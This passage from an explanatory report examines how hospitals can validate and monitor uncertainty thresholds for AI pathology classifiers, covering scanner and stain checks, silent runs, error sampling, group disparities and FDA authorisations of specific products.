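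Pocevičiūtė and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has a more basic limitation. It cannot be negative, so it does not show whether a shift is harmful. The classifiers did better on the Swedish ductal cancers than on the familiar Dutch slides, but a hospital could not tell from the distance alone that the Swedish slides were easier. A batch measure also cannot show which slides the classifier got wrong.

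### Scanner records, colour and focus

Some changes are easy to find without a neural network. A whole-slide image file usually records the scanner's make and model, the magnification and the pixel size. Software can compare these with the settings on which the laboratory validated the classifier, and stop any slide that does not match. This catches a new scanner on its first slide, unless someone has removed the record while converting or anonymising the file. It does not detect differences in the tissue or the stain. Three of the five CAMELYON17 hospitals used the same scanner, so this check alone could not tell their slides apart.

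For a colour check, software can exclude the empty glass and measure how much light the tissue absorbs in each colour channel:

absorbance = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here I is the brightness of a tissue pixel and I₀ is that of clear glass. Because haematoxylin and eosin absorb different colours, the software can estimate the amount of each dye from these values and plot the daily averages. In the experiment by Gray and colleagues, the ratio of the two dyes differed by about 8% between days in a single laboratory, so an alarm set at 3% would probably go off often without any change of hospital. Tissue with many nuclei takes up more haematoxylin, so it is better to compare slides of the same organ. A colour check can also miss differences in texture, which still revealed the hospital after colour correction in Howard and colleagues' study.

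Software can measure focus from the sharpness of edges. A common method applies a Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and takes the variance of the result. A blurred tile has few such changes and gets a low value. A sharp image of fat or mucus also gets a low value, so the software should compare tiles of similar tissue or look for a fall across the whole slide. Thick sections also look blurred, and rescanning them will not help.

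These checks point to a cause, which a large Mahalanobis distance does not. A technician can rescan a slide that is out of focus or investigate a bad batch of stain. But the model can still misread a slide that passes every check. The lobular cancers that Pocevičiūtė's group studied in 2022 came from the same Swedish hospital as the ductal ones, so their scanner records and stain probably looked much the same, yet the networks missed far more of the lobular tumour.

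## Using a threshold at a new hospital

A hospital that wants to use an uncertainty threshold has to check whether the answers the threshold accepts are right on its own slides, because results from other hospitals vary too much to predict this. The laboratory should first confirm that its slides fall within the classifier's validated use. It can then run the classifier without acting on its answers, have pathologists check a sample of them, and decide whether to keep, move or drop the threshold. The laboratory has to keep checking answers for as long as the classifier is in use.

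### Scanner, stain and specimen

Before processing any slides, the laboratory can compare its equipment and specimens with those the developer tested. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes this information for products sold in the United States. One such product, ArteraAI Breast, estimates the risk of a breast cancer spreading. Its FDA *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists two scanners, the Philips Ultra Fast and the Leica Aperio GT450 DX. The program accepts H&E slides of formalin-fixed tissue from breast surgery on previously untreated patients. A needle biopsy of the same tumour would fall outside its validated use.

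Switching between validated scanners can move a score across a nearby cut-off. In a test of ArteraAI Breast, three laboratories scanned slides from 50 patients on five days with each scanner. The program sorts patients into low and high risk by applying one cut-off to a raw score. It usually put three of the 50 patients in a different group when the slides were scanned on the Leica scanner than on the Philips. One of them was high risk in 14 of 15 Philips scans and low risk in all 15 Leica scans. Another was low risk in all five Philips scans at one laboratory and high risk in all five at another. This cut-off was for risk, but a slide close to an uncertainty cut-off could cross it in the same way.

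This check is weakest for staining. The product's validated use specifies H&E but no recipe or colour range, so a laboratory with unusually dark slides would pass. All 66 laboratories in Khan and colleagues' staining survey used H&E, but the colours of their slides varied drastically.

### A silent run on local slides

In a silent run, the classifier processes every new slide, but pathologists diagnose all the slides as usual without seeing its answers, so no patient's diagnosis depends on it. The laboratory can then compare every answer with a pathologist's diagnosis, including the answers the threshold would have accepted.

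The run also shows how many slides the threshold would defer, which is hard to predict from published figures. In cross-validation on TCGA, Dolezal and colleagues' lung classifiers accepted 82.8% of slides on average, with a range of 43.8% to 100%. Those experiments used different numbers of training slides, but all the slides came from one collection. A run should last several weeks, because stains vary much more between days than within a single day.

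Routine diagnoses are sometimes wrong. The FDA (2025) describes a study of prostate biopsies in which 12 pathologists, reading without help, answered "benign" in 113 of their 1,187 readings of slides that contained cancer or tissue suspicious for it. If a classifier misses the same cancer as the pathologist, a comparison with the pathologist's report will count its answer as right. A second pathologist, without seeing either answer, should therefore re-read the slides on which the classifier and the report disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

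### Checking accepted slides

Once the threshold is in use, a laboratory cannot judge the system from the deferred slides alone, even though pathologists diagnose all of them. The threshold accepts exactly the answers with low uncertainty, so any confident errors are among the accepted slides. Suppose it defers 100 of 1,000 slides, and pathologists find that the classifier would have been wrong on 30 of them. The threshold has caught 86% of all the errors if the 900 accepted slides contain 5 errors, but only 30% if they contain 70, and the laboratory cannot tell from the deferred slides which is the case.

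The laboratory therefore needs diagnoses for a random sample of accepted slides. If there are no errors in 300 of them, the Clopper-Pearson bound described earlier puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. A few errors raise the limit considerably:

| Accepted slides checked | Limit with no errors | Limit with one error | Limit with three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
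| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These limits assume that the laboratory fixes the sample size beforehand and does not stop early because the results look good. They also assume independent slides, so taking one slide per patient is safest. A laboratory that scans 200 slides a day could collect 300 accepted ones in two days, but spreading the sample over a month would cover more batches of stain.

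A classifier with a low overall error rate can still miss many of the cancers. If 2% of accepted slides contain cancer, a random sample of 300 will include about six. If the classifier gets all six right, that shows only that it misses at most 39% of the cancers on accepted slides. The laboratory should take a separate sample of accepted slides on which pathologists found cancer. It would need 59 of these without a miss to show that the classifier misses at most 5%. At 200 slides a day with 90% accepted, collecting them would take a little over three working weeks.

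### Moving or withdrawing the cut-off

If accepted slides contain too many errors, the laboratory has to find out whether a stricter cut-off would remove them. Suppose it finds 12 errors among 300 accepted slides, an error rate of 4%. If ten of the 12 are among the 60 most uncertain slides, deferring those 60 as well would leave two errors in 240, or 0.8%, but the deferral rate would rise from 10% to 28%. If errors no longer tend to have higher uncertainty scores than correct results, those 60 slides would contain only two or three errors, and the error rate would stay near 4%. No cut-off would then help, and the laboratory should withdraw the threshold, at least for that type of specimen.

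A new cut-off needs to be tested on slides that weren't used to choose it, because it will look better than it is on the slides that were. With a commercial product, the hospital may be unable to change the cut-off. The FDA's summary of ArteraAI Breast describes the algorithm as locked. A hospital with a similarly locked product that used an uncertainty cut-off might have to accept the product as supplied, restrict it to certain specimens or stop using it.

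### Workload and the deferral rate

If a hospital processes 200 slides a day and the deferral rate rises from 10% to 35%, pathologists must diagnose 70 slides a day instead of 20. At five minutes per slide, this takes almost six hours instead of 1 hour 40 minutes.

The share of cases deferred can be larger than the share of slides, because one deferred slide is enough to send a whole case to a pathologist. Similarly, in an FDA-reviewed study of 347 patients, the prostate-biopsy program Galen Second Read correctly left 91.6% of benign slides unflagged, but only 46.9% of the patients without cancer had no flagged slide. That is roughly the result expected if each patient had nine slides and each slide were flagged independently. With nine slides per patient, deferring 10% of slides at random would affect 61% of patients, and deferring 35% would affect 98%. Uncertain slides probably cluster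 in the same patients, so the true figures would be lower, but most of the expected saving could still disappear.

A falling deferral rate can be worse than a rising one. In the earlier example of drifting scores, deferrals at a laboratory with 200 slides a day would fall from about 25 a day to 10, while the wrong answers it accepted would rise from about one a day to seven. A fall could also be harmless, for example if the hospital had sent fewer ambiguous cases. The laboratory cannot tell from the rate alone which has happened, so it should check extra accepted slides after any clear rise or fall.

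A small change in the deferral rate takes time to detect. With a usual rate of 10%, the laboratory defers about 20 slides a day, with a standard deviation of about four, so any count from 12 to 28 is unremarkable. A fall to 7% would mean about 14 slides on a typical day, which is within that range. Over five days, however, 70 deferred slides instead of 100 would be about three standard deviations low. Slides from the same patient tend to be deferred together, which makes the counts vary more than this, so a laboratory should base its alarm on how much its own past counts have varied.

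The deferral rate may also stay constant while errors increase, for example if uncertainty rises for one diagnosis and falls for another. Regular checks of accepted slides are the only direct protection against this. Suppose a laboratory checks 30 accepted slides a week and raises an alarm if two or more are wrong. With an error rate of 1%, it would raise an alarm in about 4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, it would do so in about 45% of weeks, and would take a little over two weeks on average to detect the change. By then, at 900 accepted slides a week, the laboratory would have released about 100 wrong answers.

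Weekly checks therefore cannot replace a repeat of the silent run before a planned change, such as a new scanner, stain supplier or software version. Batch tests can give an earlier warning of an unplanned change, but pathologists still have to check whether the change has caused errors.

### Rare diagnoses

Any average over accepted slides mostly reflects the common diagnoses. Hasan and colleagues' 32-cancer classifier was 99.2% accurate on the 60% of images it accepted. That leaves roughly 19 errors among 2,300 accepted images, and they could all belong to one or two rare cancers. With every image accepted, the classifier's F1 score was 0.996 for prostate cancer but only 0.38 for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around organs such as the lungs, and 0.17 for rectal cancer.

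Some of these errors would not matter in a clinic. Rectal and colon cancers look much alike, but a pathologist usually knows where the sample came from. Mistaking a mesothelioma for lung cancer would be far more serious. Hasan and colleagues tried training the classifier to give more weight to rare cancers. This raised the average share of rare cases recognised on validation images from 67.4% to 69.7%, but lowered overall accuracy on test images from 88.0% to 87.1%. A laboratory that needs reliable answers on rare cancers may do better to defer every case where the classifier predicts a rare cancer or the clinical notes suggest one.

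Rare subtypes of a common cancer raise a similar problem. By the earlier estimates for Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' Swedish breast-cancer tiles, a threshold that defers 10% of the correct answers would lower the error rate among accepted tiles from 6.1% to about 3.1% for the ductal set, but only from 17.7% to about 15% for the lobular set. The lobular error rate, about three times the ductal rate before deferral, would be nearly five times as high afterwards.

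A threshold may also defer some tumour subtypes more often than others. Dolezal and colleagues examined the tiles the classifier was least confident about in one adenocarcinoma slide, and some showed lepidic or micropapillary growth, both recognised patterns of the disease. One slide is too few to show how often this happens. But if the classifier is usually uncertain about these patterns, patients whose tumours consist mainly of them will more often have to wait for a pathologist.

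Class imbalance in the training data can eliminate the benefit of deferral, as it did for Dolezal and colleagues when one type of lung cancer was ten times as common as the other. A laboratory should therefore ask how many slides the developer used to set the cut-off and how many of them showed the rarer diagnosis.

### Unequal results between patient groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested deferral on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models deferred more cases, but accuracy for the group where it was lowest rose less than for the others and sometimes fell.

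Whether deferral helps a group depends on how the classifier's confidence is distributed within that group. Suppose the classifier gets 40 of 100 cases right in one group. If deferral removes 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones, 15 right and 35 wrong answers remain, and accuracy falls from 40% to 30%. In a group with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, removing 25 right answers and 8 wrong ones would raise accuracy from 90% to 97%. Jones and colleagues prove that for certain symmetric distributions of confidence, accuracy before deferral determines whether deferral helps or harms.

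Their X-ray experiment resembles the problem of hospital signatures. The model had to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Models can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid, and then fail on patients with fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because their condition may still be undiagnosed or untreated. As the model deferred more cases, accuracy in its worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On a collection of sentence pairs, deferring half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

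Some of this difference could arise because the groups started with different accuracies. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each model with an imaginary rule that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but ignored which group they came from. The worst group did substantially better under this rule. Replacing softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

The most successful remedy was to train the model for similar accuracy in every group, after which deferral helped all of them. This requires training cases labelled by group. Pathology collections often record the hospital and scanner but often lack the patient's ancestry, so the method should be easier to apply to hospitals and scanners than to ancestry.

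Evidence on patient groups in pathology is less direct. In the FDA's summary of ArteraAI Breast, the 10-year risk of metastasis in the high-risk category was 6.4% for African American patients and 20.1% for White patients. The first figure is based on only four metastases, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The FDA's summary of a related product, ArteraAI Prostate, shows a difference in the opposite direction. In its low-risk category, the 10-year risk was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for other men, but the study included only 72 African American men. Neither result concerns deferral, but they suggest that the same cut-off can correspond to different risks in different groups, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

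A hospital should therefore calculate both the deferral rate and the error rate among accepted slides for each group. If a group supplies 30 of 300 sampled slides, finding no errors in them shows only that the group's error rate is below about 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 error-free accepted slides from that group alone.

### Whether pathologists trust the answers

Reader studies measure how a program changes pathologists' diagnoses. RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database* reports one for Paige Prostate, a program that points out the area of a biopsy most suspicious for cancer. Pathologists read 171 slide images with cancer and 356 benign ones, once with the program and once without it. The program improved their detection of cancer by 7.3% and had no effect on their readings of benign slides.

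The study of Galen Second Read has more detailed results. The same 12 pathologists first diagnosed each slide alone, then reviewed any benign diagnosis that the program flagged as suspicious:

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of slides with cancer or suspicious tissue identified correctly | 1,074 of 1,187 (90.5%) | 1,115 of 1,187 (93.9%) |
| Readings of benign slides identified correctly | 1,027 of 1,127 (91.1%) | 991 of 1,127 (87.9%) |

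The pathologists corrected 41 of their 113 missed diagnoses and wrongly changed 36 correct benign diagnoses. In a separate study of slides initially called benign, the program flagged 81% of those that contained cancer or suspicious tissue. If it flagged the same share here, it flagged about 92 of the 113, and the pathologists rejected more than half of those correct warnings.

Pathologists responded very differently to the warnings, so how much a warning helps depends heavily on the pathologist as well as the program. Two corrected none of their 11 missed diagnoses. Another corrected eight of nine, but also changed 11 of 86 correct benign diagnoses to wrong ones.

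These studies provide little evidence about trust in accepted answers, because pathologists in both still had to diagnose every slide. Under a threshold rule, they might never see an accepted slide, or might only sign off the classifier's answer. Someone who knows that the system deferred the difficult slides may look less carefully at the rest. A laboratory could test this by asking pathologists to sign off accepted answers for past slides, including a few it knows are wrong, and counting how many of those errors they notice.

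### What US regulators require

US authorisations specify the slides on which a product may be used:

| Product | Specimen | Named scanners | What the product's cut-off divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | Prostate needle biopsies | Philips Ultra Fast | Suspicious or not suspicious for cancer |
| Galen Second Read | Prostate needle biopsies initially diagnosed as benign | Philips Ultra Fast | High or low likelihood of cancer |
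| ArteraAI Prostate | Untreated prostate biopsies with non-metastatic cancer, from men aged 55 or over | Philips Ultra Fast, plus scanners added under an approved plan | Low, intermediate or high risk |
| ArteraAI Breast | Breast surgery specimens from adults with certain early invasive cancers | Philips Ultra Fast and Leica Aperio GT450 DX | Low or high risk |

All four use H&E slides of formalin-fixed tissue. Galen Second Read is now called Ibex Prostate Detect (Clarke, 2025, *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic*). ArteraAI Breast is the newest, with an FDA decision dated 4 May 2026.

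The FDA (2025) order for ArteraAI Prostate sets rules for all products of this type, which estimate the outlook for patients with cancer. The label must state the specimen type, give information about inputs such as the scanners, and describe situations in which the product may fail, such as poor image quality or particular groups of patients. The manufacturer must test the product on data independent of those used to develop it and report results for relevant patient groups. The order does not require each hospital to test the product on its own slides, although other laboratory rules may.

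Manufacturers can get some future changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on how to do this for products that use AI. A plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

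The plan for ArteraAI Breast covers additional FDA-cleared scanners and file formats if the manufacturer validates them for use with the product. It does not cover a new cut-off for a hospital whose stain shifts the scores. A manufacturer could presumably propose such a change in a plan, with a method for testing it on local slides. If no plan covers it, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

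Some products already withhold an answer when an image is unsuitable. Galen Second Read measures how much tissue a slide contains and how much of it is out of focus, and gives a cancer score only if both are within set limits. For the two ArteraAI products, laboratory staff must check that the image is sharp, complete and free of defects before uploading it. Separate software, such as the FDA-cleared quality-control program Aperio iQC DX, can do part of this work. Imaging Technology News (2026), which describes the program, lists air bubbles, pen marks, missing tissue and blur among the faults that can affect slide images.

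The FDA's descriptions of how the four products operate do not mention an uncertainty cut-off. The products' cut-offs divide slides or patients by likelihood of cancer or by risk, and a slide just below the line is put in the same category as one far below it. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), a consultancy's review, counts seven authorised algorithms for analysing whole-slide images as of April 2026, so another authorised product may use an uncertainty cut-off. None of the four is authorised to replace a pathologist's diagnosis. Galen Second Read's authorisation rules out using its results to exclude cancer or to avoid a pathologist's review, which is how a threshold rule would use them for the benign slides it accepts.
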